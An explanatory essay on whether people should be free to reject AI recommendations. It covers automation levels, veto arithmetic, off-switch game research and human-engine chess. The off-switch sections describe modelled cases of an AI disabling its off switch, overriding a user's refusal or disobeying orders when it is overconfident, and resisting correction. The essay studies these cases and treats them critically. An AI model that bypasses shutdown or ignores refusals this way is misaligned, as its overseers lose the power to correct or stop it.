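# Should people be free to reject what an AI system recommends, and what does that mean for delegating decisions to it?

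## What does it mean to be free to reject a machine's recommendation?

AI systems recommend chess moves, driving routes, diagnoses, payments and changes to computer code. A recommendation is an action that the system proposes and nobody has carried out yet. The operator is whoever is in a position to accept, reject or stop it, such as a driver, a radiologist, a benefits officer or someone monitoring screens. Engineers and lawyers usually call this person the "human in the loop". The label does little to settle whether a system is safe, though people often use it as if it did. Some operators can refuse any recommendation and others can refuse none, and a bystander may not be able to tell which is which.

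In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. The news report *Korean Go master impressed by Google programmer playing for AI* described how Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer and strong amateur player, watched AlphaGo's moves on a monitor and placed its stones on the board. The American Go E-Journal (2016) reprinted the opening of Cade Metz's *Wired* account of the most famous of those moves, the 37th of the second game. In Metz's account, Huang takes a black stone from the bowl without looking and places it in a mostly empty part of the board, and Lee freezes, then gets up and walks out.

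Most professionals would not have considered that move, but Huang's job was to put it on the board, whatever he thought of it. He was DeepMind's lead programmer, according to a photo caption in *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (Chouard, 2016). Yet accounts of the match describe him as copying moves, never choosing them, and Lee said afterwards that Huang's machine-like manner had impressed him.

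A driver using a navigation app is in nearly the opposite position. If the app recommends the motorway, the driver can turn left instead, perhaps because they hate the motorway or know that the junction floods. The app recalculates, and nobody asks the driver for a reason.

Huang placed every one of AlphaGo's stones but had no part in deciding where they went, so who carries out an action is a poor guide to who had a choice about it. Recommending an action, deciding that it will happen and executing it are separate jobs, and people and machines can split them in almost any way. AlphaGo decided and Huang executed. The app recommends, and the driver both decides and executes. An automatic emergency brake decides and executes by itself.

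Rejecting a recommendation means declining it before it is carried out. Overriding means replacing or reversing what the system has chosen or is already doing, as when a driver steers against a lane-keeping system. Delegating means letting the system act without a person approving each action. A driver who lets the car handle the braking has delegated it, and may still keep the power to override it.

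A person can also stop a machine without taking over from it. In the late 1970s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on a remote-controlled arm that could run through a stored sequence of movements. Its operator could interrupt the sequence by pulling on the control stick, which restored manual control, or by pressing a stop button, after which the arm did nothing until the operator signalled again.

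Permission to reject a recommendation means that the rules, the contract or the system's design allow a person to say no. Ability to reject it means having the time, information, skill and protection from penalty needed to use that permission. During the Notre-Dame fire of April 2019, people were free to treat the cathedral's alarm as false but had very little means of finding out whether it was. The alarm was not an AI system, but *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) includes the fire among its case studies because people had to confirm what the machine had detected before anyone called the fire brigade. The monitoring office received the message "fire" with no exact location. The employee on duty was three days into the job and working without supervision. He telephoned a guard, who faced a six-minute climb to the attic and went up the wrong staircase, into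 the building next door. More than half an hour passed between the first detection and the call to the brigade.

Penalties can also make permission to reject a recommendation meaningless. A clerk may be formally allowed to reject the software's advice, but will soon learn not to if a manager questions every rejection. European law now requires "meaningful" or "effective" human oversight of some systems, in an attempt to ensure that people are able to reject a recommendation as well as permitted to.

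### From advice to automatic action

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what men do better than machines, such as judgement, and what machines do better than men, such as responding fast. A list like that helps to divide tasks between people and machines, but it doesn't describe a task that a person and a computer do together. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed tasks of this kind in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles, in which a person on the surface supervises a partly independent machine below. They proposed a scale of levels of automation. Sheridan later wrote in his textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the scale was meant to counter a popular notion that systems were either automated or not.

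The version that most people now cite comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In paraphrase, it runs:

1. The computer gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer lays out a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
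6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides and acts with no regard to the person.

Levels 5 to 7 matter most for the freedom to reject. Suppose an AI system pays a company's invoices. At level 5 it prepares a payment of £4,000 and waits for the bookkeeper to approve it, so the supplier doesn't get paid while the bookkeeper is on holiday. At level 6 it announces that it will send the money at noon unless somebody objects, so the payment can go out while the bookkeeper is away. At level 7 it sends the money first and notifies the bookkeeper afterwards.

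Levels 5 and 6 both let the bookkeeper reject the payment, and a bookkeeper who reads every message at once would get the same result from either. If the bookkeeper doesn't respond, the system makes the payment at level 6 but not at level 5. Suppose an operator looks at a share *a* of the proposals in time and objects to a share *r* of those. A system that needs approval carries out *a*(1 − *r*) of its proposals, while a system that acts unless the operator objects carries out 1 − *ar*. The difference is 1 − *a*, the share of proposals that nobody looked at in time, whatever the value of *r*. For example, an operator who looks at 90% of proposals and objects to 5% of those lets through 85.5% under the approval rule and 95.5% under the veto rule.

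That calculation assumes that the operator judges equally well under both rules, which is probably too optimistic. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, may well be stronger when agreeing takes no effort and objecting takes some. Waiting for approval looks like the more cautious rule, and it makes sense for paying an invoice, but it would make an emergency brake less safe.

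People also need enough time to use a veto. ARI, an American policy group, wants at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation of a lethal attack and the attack itself. With less time than that, it would presume human judgement unreliable in many settings. Even five seconds, though plenty of time to press a button, seems very little time to discover that the target is an ambulance. ARI also considers interface design, training and experience important, but none of them can help much without enough time.

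At level 7, people can no longer reject a recommendation and can only override it. How useful that is depends on whether anyone can undo the action, which may be possible with a bank payment but not with a collision.

Parasuraman and colleagues restate the ten levels, but they also split the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and let each stage have its own level. Separate levels can describe cases that a single level can't, such as Huang's in Seoul, where the choice of move was automatic and he carried it out entirely by hand. A navigation app heavily automates the gathering and analysis but leaves the steering to the driver. A designer still can't tell from the levels which one to pick. Critics made the same complaint about the 1978 scale, and Sheridan replies in his textbook that its creators never meant it to give such guidance.

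### Refusing a route, choosing a route, shaping the search

The ladder mostly records who has the last word, rather than how far a person's judgement shapes what they finally accept or refuse. Chiodo and colleagues offer a way to measure that influence, using the oracle machine from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with what programs can and cannot compute. An oracle machine is an ordinary program that can pause at certain points, send out a question, and continue from an answer it did not work out itself. If the operator takes the place of the oracle, we can count how often a human answer can change the result.

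A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different final outputs. The operator may also reply with an emergency stop, which halts the program at once with no output. Chiodo and colleagues do not count that empty result as a different output. Their example is a driver who wants a route.

In *trivial monitoring*, the driver enters a start and a destination, and the program returns one route. This involves no real questions, since the same start and destination give every driver the same route. The driver can only take the route, ignore it or switch the program off, and the last two have the same effect.

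In an *endpoint action*, the program returns several routes with labels such as "fastest", "most fuel efficient" or "passes fuel stations regularly". The driver answers a single real question, which route to take, and that answer is the output.

In an *involved interaction*, the driver begins with "I want to visit my sibling". The program asks when, by what time, with what luggage and with whom. It may then suggest a driving route, or it may suggest taking the train, choosing a date nearer the sibling's birthday, or staying at home because of the weather. The program asks more than one real question, and the number isn't fixed in advance.

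By these categories, some of the ten levels differ less than they seem to. Levels 4, 5 and 6 differ in who acts and in what happens if the operator doesn't respond, but all three are trivial monitoring if the operator can only accept or reject a single proposal. Levels 2 and 3 look like endpoint actions. No level obviously corresponds to involved interaction, because the scale starts from options the computer has already produced.

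Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics leaves out human limits. Mathematically, a fixed series of twenty yes-or-no questions is equivalent to one menu of every combination of answers, which would have 2²⁰ entries, a little over a million. A driver can answer twenty questions but cannot read a million routes, so two designs that permit the same choices on paper can differ greatly in which choices people are able to make. It is also hard to check from outside which setup a system has, because a program can ask a person an important question and then discard the answer.

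Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, arguing that a person who enters the process more often has more chances to catch errors and bring in values. They admit that long exchanges can cause fatigue and that it becomes harder to trace afterwards who caused what. Their argument also has a gap, because in the mathematics the oracle must give the answers fixed by the problem, whereas a person may give others. The result that more human input widens the range of problems a person and machine could solve together is about reductions between functions, and it doesn't show that a particular driver's input will produce a better route.

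Still, the formal account makes clear that a bare right to refuse stops an action but does not choose what happens instead. The driver who rejects the only route offered still has to get to the sibling's house, and will take whatever route they know. A doctor who rejects a diagnosis still has a sick patient, and a chess player who rejects the engine's move must make another, since the rules don't allow a pass. If an operator cancels an automatic braking manoeuvre, the car continues at the speed it had. The value of the refusal depends on the fallback, which may be excellent, dreadful or simply what was going to happen anyway.

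A bare refusal is still useful because it requires less of the operator than any alternative. Chiodo and colleagues found that none of the ten design patterns in a published catalogue of human-in-the-loop systems has the person abort the task instead of correcting it. They point out that correcting effectively requires someone as capable as the AI at the original task, whereas aborting requires only someone who can recognise an error. For example, many passengers who could not fly a plane would notice that it was heading for a mountain. As machines get better at a task, fewer people will be able to supply the right answer, and the only operators available may be people who can still spot a wrong one.

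Whether people should be free to reject a machine's recommendation depends on several other questions. Do refusals lead to better outcomes often enough to outweigh the times they lead to worse ones? Can people tell which recommendations to refuse? If they can't, and the machine decides better than they do, is there any reason left to give them the choice? How much time, information and protection from an annoyed employer do people need to be able to refuse, and not just be permitted to? The freedom to refuse also affects blame, because it is convenient to blame a person who could have said no. Advocates of meaningful human control want a system to respond to human reasons and its actions to be traceable to someone who understands and answers for them, which requires much more than naming someone to blame after an accident. Some actions happen too fast, or in too great a number, for anyone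 to refuse them one by one. The last real chance to refuse those comes before the machine starts, when someone decides whether to delegate to it.

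## When does the option to reject improve the outcome?

Letting people reject an AI system's recommendations improves results if the bad recommendations they reject matter more than the good ones. The benefit is easier to see than the harm. Doctors will probably remember catching a machine's mistake, but they may never find out that a diagnosis they rejected was correct.

Take the bookkeeper again, with an AI system that needs approval for every payment. The system is right with probability *p*, where "right" means that making the payment is better than whatever the bookkeeper would do instead. The bookkeeper rejects a share *r* of the wrong recommendations and a share *q* of the right ones. Rejecting a wrong recommendation gains *G* on average. Rejecting a right one, which is a wrong rejection, loses *L*. Compared with a system that simply pays everything, the veto is worth

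(1 − *p*)*rG* − *pqL*

per recommendation. Payments that the bookkeeper accepts don't appear in the formula, because they would have gone through anyway. Even the missed errors, meaning the wrong payments that the bookkeeper accepts, leave the company no worse off than it would be without a veto. The veto therefore helps only if

*r*/*q* > *pL* / ((1 − *p*)*G*).

The left side measures how well the bookkeeper tells wrong payments from right ones. The right side is the odds that the system is right, multiplied by the ratio of the loss from a wrong rejection to the gain from a correct one.

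Suppose the bookkeeper stops 60% of the wrong payments and 2% of the right ones (*r* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.02). Let *L* be 1, which might stand for £100 in late fees and supplier irritation.

| System is right | *G* | Wrong payments stopped per 1,000 | Right payments stopped per 1,000 | Value of the veto per decision | *r*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 30 | 19 | +0.011 | 19 |
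| 99% | 1 | 6 | 19.8 | −0.0138 | 99 |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 19.8 | +0.0402 | 9.9 |

The bookkeeper is equally skilled in every row, with a ratio of 30. But when the system is right 99% of the time, there are only a fifth as many errors left to catch and slightly more good payments to block by mistake, so the same habits now do harm. The veto starts to make results worse once the system is right more than about 96.8% of the time. At 99%, even a bookkeeper who stopped every wrong payment would prevent only 10 errors in a thousand payments, while still blocking nearly 20 good ones. Keeping a veto "just in case" as the system improves may therefore make things worse.

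The veto can still be justified when errors are rare, if they are serious enough. When the system is right 99% of the time, the same bookkeeper's veto improves the outcome if the benefit of stopping a wrong payment is more than 3.3 times the harm of a wrong rejection. That could easily be true if the system's few errors include sending the company's savings to a fraudster.

*G* has to be the average gain over the errors people actually catch, though, because the average over all errors can mislead. Suppose ten payments in a thousand are wrong. Nine would lose 1 each and the tenth would lose 91, so the average loss is 10. A bookkeeper who stops six of the ten at random saves 60 on average. One who always stops six of the small ones also catches 60% of the errors but saves only 6, and the veto again costs 0.0138 per decision. People may miss the large error if it is fraud, because a competent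 fraudster's invoice looks like any other.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a related criterion for deciding whether a person or an automatic system should detect failures. It requires the probability of a failure, the probabilities of a miss and a false alarm for both the person and the system, and estimates of the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit from right ones.

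Their method resembles signal detection theory, which studies how people and instruments pick out a signal from noise. Under that theory, the bookkeeper should reject an odd-looking invoice only if its oddity is more than *pL* / ((1 − *p*)*G*) times as common among wrong payments as among right ones. If the oddity is 25 times as common among wrong payments, and *G* and *L* are equal, they should reject the invoice when the system is right 95% of the time but not when it is right 99% of the time. If the bookkeeper followed this rule perfectly, the veto would do no harm beyond the time it took, because at worst they would stop rejecting anything. The veto does harm in the example because the bookkeeper keeps a threshold that suited a worse system. How well real people adjust their thresholds is an empirical question.

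### What the person does instead

All of this assumes that the person has a sound alternative. If the outcome of a rejection is worse by *d* than the bookkeeper expected, each rejection reduces the total gain by *d*, whether or not the recommendation was wrong. At 95%, the bookkeeper rejects 49 payments in a thousand for a total gain of 11, so a *d* of about 0.22 cancels the gain.

The alternative to the AI's recommendation is often the person's own answer, which may also be wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (March 2026) gives a formula for this case, based on how often the person and the AI are each right and how often the person follows correct and incorrect advice. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 72% of cases, only the doctor is right in 8%, and only the AI is right in 18%. A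 doctor who always follows the AI is right 90% of the time.

To beat that, the doctor has to reject the AI's answer mainly when it is wrong. If they stick to their own answer in half of the cases where only they are right, and in a tenth of the cases where only the AI is right, the pair scores 92.2%. If they stick to it in 70% and 40% of those cases, the pair scores 88.4%, and the hospital would have done better to let the AI decide. In the second scenario, the doctor corrects more of the AI's errors but also rejects too many of its correct answers.

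The same paper compares this with asking the doctor and the AI separately and having a second doctor break ties. With the figures above, the tie-breaking method is right 92.8% of the time, and nobody has to judge whether to trust the AI. But if doctors are right only 60% of the time, the method's accuracy falls to about 79%, and they would do much better to accept whatever the AI recommends. *Beyond AI advice* points out that when an AI is more accurate than people, readily accepting its advice can be the better approach even if they are poor at telling its good advice from its bad.

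A person is more likely to be right to reject a recommendation if they have relevant information that the AI lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how far the person's information overlaps with the AI's, and uses this to work out whether the person, the AI or the AI-assisted person should decide. For example, a physician may disagree with a recommendation because they don't realise that it already accounts for a key test result, and so adjust for that result a second time. But a physician who disagrees because they know that the patient has stopped taking their tablets may have new evidence that the recommendation doesn't account for.

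### Why a machine might let people refuse

The bookkeeper's software waits for approval because somebody built it that way. A more capable AI system might be able to act without asking or disable its off switch. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the worry as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with the fixed goal of fetching coffee is more likely to succeed if nobody can switch it off, whether or not it has a survival instinct.

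*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) analyses what changes when a machine aims to benefit a person but is uncertain what would benefit them. In the game, the machine moves first. It can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or press the off switch. The action is worth *u* to the person, and switching off is worth zero. The machine receives the same payoff as the person but has only a probability distribution over *u*.

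Assume for now that the person is rational, in the sense that they allow the action if it is good for them and refuse it if it is bad. Writing E for the average over the machine's probabilities, waiting is worth E[max(*u*, 0)], because the person keeps the good cases and replaces the bad ones with zero. The best that the machine can do without asking is max(E[*u*], 0). Letting the person refuse therefore gains

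E[max(*u*, 0)] − max(E[*u*], 0),

which is never negative. It is positive whenever the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. The off switch is useful to the machine because the person's choice to press it, or not, is evidence about *u*.

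For example, suppose *u* is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. Waiting for the person's decision has an expected value of 8, because the person refuses whenever *u* is −20. If the person instead answers wrongly with probability *e*, whichever answer is right, the expected value of waiting is 8 − 12*e*, which is below 4 when *e* exceeds one third.

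This is the veto inequality again, with *p* = 0.8, *G* = 20, *L* = 10, *r* = 1 − *e* and *q* = *e*. For the bookkeeper, *p* was how often the system is right, but here it is the machine's own estimate of that. If the machine puts the probability of +10 at 99%, the highest human error rate at which waiting is still worthwhile drops from 33% to about 2%. If it is certain that the action is good, any chance of a wrong refusal makes waiting a loss. An overconfident machine will therefore use too high a value of *p* and bypass the people who could have corrected it, even if it does the calculation correctly.

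Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't treat every case of an AI system bypassing its off switch as a failure. In their example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and they think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. It is fairly clear what the car should do, and the toddler couldn't make a better decision.

A constant error rate is also a crude picture of adults, who probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the probability that the person allows an action, π(*u*), rise smoothly with its value. If the machine's beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait becomes

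σ²E[π′(*u*)] − |μ|Pr(*C*),

where π′ is the rate at which approval rises with value and *C* is the event that the person overturns the machine's best guess. The quantity |μ|Pr(*C*) is what the machine would expect to lose if lightning struck the off switch equally often. The quantity σ²E[π′(*u*)] is what it gains because people, unlike lightning, are more likely to stop a bad action than a good one. Greater uncertainty makes that gain larger, as does a person whose approval tracks their interests more closely.

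Making a machine extremely unsure of what people want makes it less useful, even if it seems safer. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the value of the game peaked when the machine was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified, and exaggerated doubt reduced that value more when the machine had more actions to choose from.

The benefit of refusal also depends partly on giving switching off a value of zero. Stopping is not always safe, for example when a car stops dead in the fast lane. If stopping in the example above were as bad as the mistake itself, at −20, refusal would gain nothing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines good shutdown behaviour relative to particular circumstances, because different behaviour may be desirable in different ones.

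### When the machine has reason not to listen

Very small error rates can remove an AI's incentive to ask before acting. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an AI assistant, Rob, that could book a hotel for its user, Alice. Rob treats the value of the booking to Alice as equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5, because Alice has a 90% chance of saying yes, and the booking is then worth 45 on average. Because asking adds only 0.5, an error rate above about 1.2% makes it worse than booking without asking. Errors could occur because Alice is mistaken about what she wants, Alice lies, or Rob mishears her.

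If Rob starts out less confident, believing for example that the value could be anywhere from −40 to 60, asking is worth 18 and booking is worth 10. He would then do better to ask even if Alice gave the wrong answer 30% of the time. So whether the machine defers depends heavily on its prior, the probabilities it starts from. This is awkward because the off-switch game seemed to avoid the need to specify human values correctly in advance, and specifying the right prior over those values is presumably just as hard.

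Neth also separates learning from deferring. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and still choose what to do, he would lose nothing by listening. But if Rob is already 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, and the error rate is 2%, he would book it whatever she said. The mathematics gives a machine a reason to consult people, but not necessarily to do as they say.

Perhaps Rob is right to ignore Alice. If it is 90% likely that she wants the hotel, and she sometimes says no by mistake, her refusal isn't very strong evidence that she doesn't want it. Neth accepts that this reasoning looks fine if the prior is sensible. It looks much worse if the prior is strange and the decision is permanent, as in an example borrowed from Russell, where a machine might fix climate change in a way that permanently turns the sky orange.

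*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives orders and a machine that infers the person's preferences from those orders and chooses whether to obey. The paper proves that the best possible machine obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the machine can do better by sometimes disobeying. The gain is eventually largest with the people who decide worst, although the machine learns their preferences more slowly because their orders are less informative. An example would be a self-driving car that ignored the command when a child switched on manual mode by accident.

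That advantage depends on a good model of what the person cares about. When Milli and colleagues left relevant features out of the machine's model, it obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a machine that simply followed orders. For example, a machine choosing flats with a model that includes rent and floor space but not noise would treat a refusal of the big, cheap flat beside the airport as a mistake. When they added irrelevant features instead, the machine obeyed more often and still did better than one that simply followed orders.

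Milli and colleagues also tested a partial remedy. The machine obeyed its first ten orders and checked how many of them fit its model. If too few did, it kept obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide when to follow orders but should "err on the side of obedience" in the meantime. This seems right to the extent that a machine is bad at detecting what its own model leaves out. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Carey that even within this framework, a machine can resist correction if it has a wrong prior about how rational people are or what they value.

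Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, brought the model closer to working software by having the machine learn a person's tastes, such as how much butter they like in a risotto, from a list of choices. They ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 slightly unreliable choices, and compared four ways of estimating the person's tastes. The three methods that tracked uncertainty sometimes deferred to the person, while the one that produced only a single best estimate never did. Benavoli and colleagues regard the single-estimate method as equivalent to an ordinary neural network, and take the result as a reason to use methods that represent uncertainty.

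Benavoli and colleagues also corrected an oddity in an earlier extension, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), in which chance decides whether the person is rational and an irrational person always picks the worse option. In their 2025 version, people mostly go wrong when two options are close. When the researchers added a penalty for communicating, a machine with no uncertainty bypassed even a perfectly rational person, since it would incur the penalty and learn nothing by asking.

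### When each side knows something different

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. That assumption fails when the machine has better sensors or has read a million lines of code. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that bypassing the person can then be the machine's best choice, even if the person is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

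In one example, a machine has found some code for deleting files. The code works on only one version of the operating system, either the old or the new. Only the person knows which version the computer runs, and only the machine has information about which version the code works on. All four combinations of computer version and code version are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth zero.

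| Computer runs | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, a person with the old version should refuse, since agreeing would average −1, and a person with the new version should agree, since that averages +2. This policy averages 1 over all four cases. The machine does better by running old-version code without asking and asking only about new-version code. The person can then infer from the question which code the machine has found, and the average rises to 7/4. If the machine could tell the person which code it had, they could choose correctly in every case and average 2. Here, leaving the person uninformed lowers the average more than bypassing them does.

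A machine may defer less to a person who is better informed. Garber and colleagues give a variant with three versions of the operating system, in which the person at first sees only the first digit of the version number. The machine's best policy is then to ask every time. When the person can see the whole number, the best policy is to ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the person gets fewer chances to refuse. Giving the machine less information can also reduce those chances, as can letting it send one extra message, which in some games takes it from always asking to almost never asking.

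These examples are built to prove that this can happen, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often it happens outside such games. They also assume a single round, free human feedback and a rational person. The machine bypasses the person only when that raises their shared payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still matter, because a payoff function may leave out some of what the person cares about, so a policy that maximises it isn't necessarily the best one for them.

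In the file example, a request for approval carries information. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, examines what happens when the person misses that information. A warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf, and its sensors show that the shelf bracket will give way. The human supervisor can't see this and knows only that 30% of such grabs are hazardous. A safe grab is worth 430 and a hazardous one −840, so the supervisor values the proposal at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it. Asking for a review would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing the supervisor's decision, so the robot goes ahead, and the load probably falls into the aisle.

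The robot and its supervisor want the same thing, and the supervisor has a working veto, but they lack a shared understanding that the robot asks only when something is wrong. With that understanding, the request alone is enough for the supervisor to stop the grab. Tong puts the average gain at 96 per proposal compared with never asking, even after deducting for the requests. When a system asks permission for everything, its supervisor can't infer from a request that something is wrong.

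Tong's model builds on *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), a model with many steps that penalizes both asking and overseeing. At each step the AI either acts or asks, while the person either trusts it or checks. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, a move towards autonomy that benefits the AI cannot harm the person. They treat those conditions as requirements for designers to meet and don't assume that they hold naturally. In one simulation, the AI had to cross a grid containing lava. The simulated overseer did not know the destination and, when asked for help, picked at random among the moves that avoided the lava. The pair learned to reach the goal without any safety violations. So the alternative to a bad recommendation doesn't always have to be well chosen, as long as it is safe and the AI can continue from there.

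In both models, the person can intervene only if the AI asks. The models are therefore useful for studying when an AI should ask, but they can't show what happens when it fails to ask when it should.

### Deference without doubt

The off-switch game describes an ideal agent that maximises expected value, and present-day AI systems may not resemble one. Neth points out that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a decision rule. If these systems let people stop them, it may be for more ordinary reasons, such as their training. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in which training rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown until accepting correction becomes a stable habit.

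Other researchers want to build deference into the machine's objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate utilities and defines a working off switch as one where, if the machine waits and the person says "off", the machine must end up off. In an adapted version of the game by Garber and colleagues, those utilities guarantee that the machine accepts correction, without relying on doubt about what people prefer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the doubt but also gives shutdown commands strict priority. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of success at other tasks can outweigh one disobeyed command.

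Strict priority would prevent Rob from reasoning itself into overriding Alice. But it would not improve Alice's refusals, and a machine that always stops on command will also stop when the toddler tells it to.

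## What is a human veto worth in chess and Go?

Chess is one of the better places to study the value of a human veto, because every game ends in a score and chess programs, usually called engines, went from weaker than the best players to far stronger in about twenty years. In assisted chess, an engine recommends moves and a person decides which one to play.

After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov proposed Advanced Chess, in which each player can consult a chess engine. Kasparov (2010) wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he wanted to produce the highest level of chess ever played by making people and machines partners. In June 1998 he played six games of Advanced Chess in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, without computers. With computers, they drew 3–3. The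 blog Teeming Multitudes (2010) quotes Kasparov as saying that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

Ten games between two people don't prove much, but it makes sense that sharing an engine would narrow a gap in skill. It doesn't always close it. The Independent's *Chess* column reported that Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the same format a year later. Neither match shows what the human decisions were worth, because nobody played the engines alone against the assisted players.

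### Two amateurs and three computers

The first big "freestyle" tournament, in 2005, came closer to that comparison. Entrants could use any help they liked, and some simply let an engine play. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), the winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, using three ordinary computers and four engines. They were rated 1685 and just under 1400, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the event. Under the standard rating formula, a player that far behind should score about one point in 300 games. In the final, the amateurs beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2.5 to 1.5, though he also had computers and a strong colleague.

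Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on. Each explored some of the lines, and then they compared the engines' evaluations, allowing for how each engine tended to score certain kinds of position. This gave them far more influence than the right to refuse a single recommendation would have.

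They sometimes rejected the engines' first choice. In the game that decided the final, almost every engine ranked a small pawn move first. They moved their queen instead, reasoning that Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. They played the pawn move one turn later and went on to win. The win doesn't show that the engines' move order was worse, and some of the credit belongs to the opening, which Stephen had already tested in hundreds of games. Their method also failed at times. In an earlier match, when their opponent was in trouble and short of time, they argued about what to do and missed the best continuation.

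Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong players with a worse process (reprinted in Los Thunderlads, *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*). Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, later compared the same people's results in ordinary and assisted tournaments and found that the skills that won assisted games were unrelated, or even negatively related, to traditional chess skill. If that is right, a strong player isn't necessarily a good judge of when to reject an engine's move.

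The amateurs' advantage didn't last. Nickel (2007) reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that by June 2007 an engine playing by itself on 32 processors had come first among 112 entrants in a qualifying event. Five of the ten qualifiers were engines without human help. No grandmaster qualified, and the ZackS account finished 54th. A player working with an engine still won the final, but ten years later an engine playing alone won a major freestyle event, and the best human-assisted entry came third.

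### When almost every game is a draw

Correspondence chess gives people nearly ideal conditions for using a veto well. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and players in its 32nd world championship final had 50 days for every ten moves. They were also highly skilled and faced no punishment for ignoring the engine.

Jon Edwards, the American who won that final, used to find moves that his engines missed. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes one game in which the engines of the time favoured castling on move 21. Castling would have left him a pawn ahead, but in an endgame his opponent could hold by blocking the dark squares. He moved a rook instead and won on move 77. Edwards says newer engines have changed everything, and that the main hope left for people may be to exploit small advantages through long manoeuvres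 in positions where the pawns are locked.

Edwards tried this in his game against Sergey Osipov in the final, spending 37 moves rearranging his pieces to get Osipov to move one pawn forward one square. He called it "a sequence that no computer would consider or find", in a passage quoted in the forum thread *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*. The game was a draw after 119 moves.

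Most of the other games were draws too. *32nd ICCF WC statistics* lists 119 draws in 136 games, and one player lost 13 of the 17 games that weren't draws. Without that player's games, only 4 of 120 had a winner. Edwards won two games, one of which he attributes to a clerical error, and took the title on a tie-break. In the 34th final, which began in December 2024, 54% of the games had finished by August 2026, all as draws, according to Tani (2026) in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, an ICCF document. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the share of draws at around 98% in many tournaments.

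The draw rates show that a veto can now gain very little. In terms of the veto inequality, the engine is almost always right and its rare errors seldom lose a game. But the draw rates don't quite show that the human contribution is worthless. Both sides have a person and an engine, so two equally useful people would cancel each other out. And if perfect play leads to a draw, as most players suspect, no human insight can beat an opponent who makes no mistakes.

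Wrongly rejecting a move can also do very little harm, since many positions offer several moves that all keep the draw. Edwards's 37-move manoeuvre gained him nothing but apparently did him no harm. The human mistakes that still decide games may be clerical. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, one poster wrote in 2023 that the event might produce only one win, from a blunder in copying out the engine's move.

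Organisers are looking for ways to make results vary again. Nickel's tournament is testing a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist, which splits the points 3–1 in a drawn game if one player finishes with more material. It is unclear whether this will reward human judgement or just give the engines a new target.

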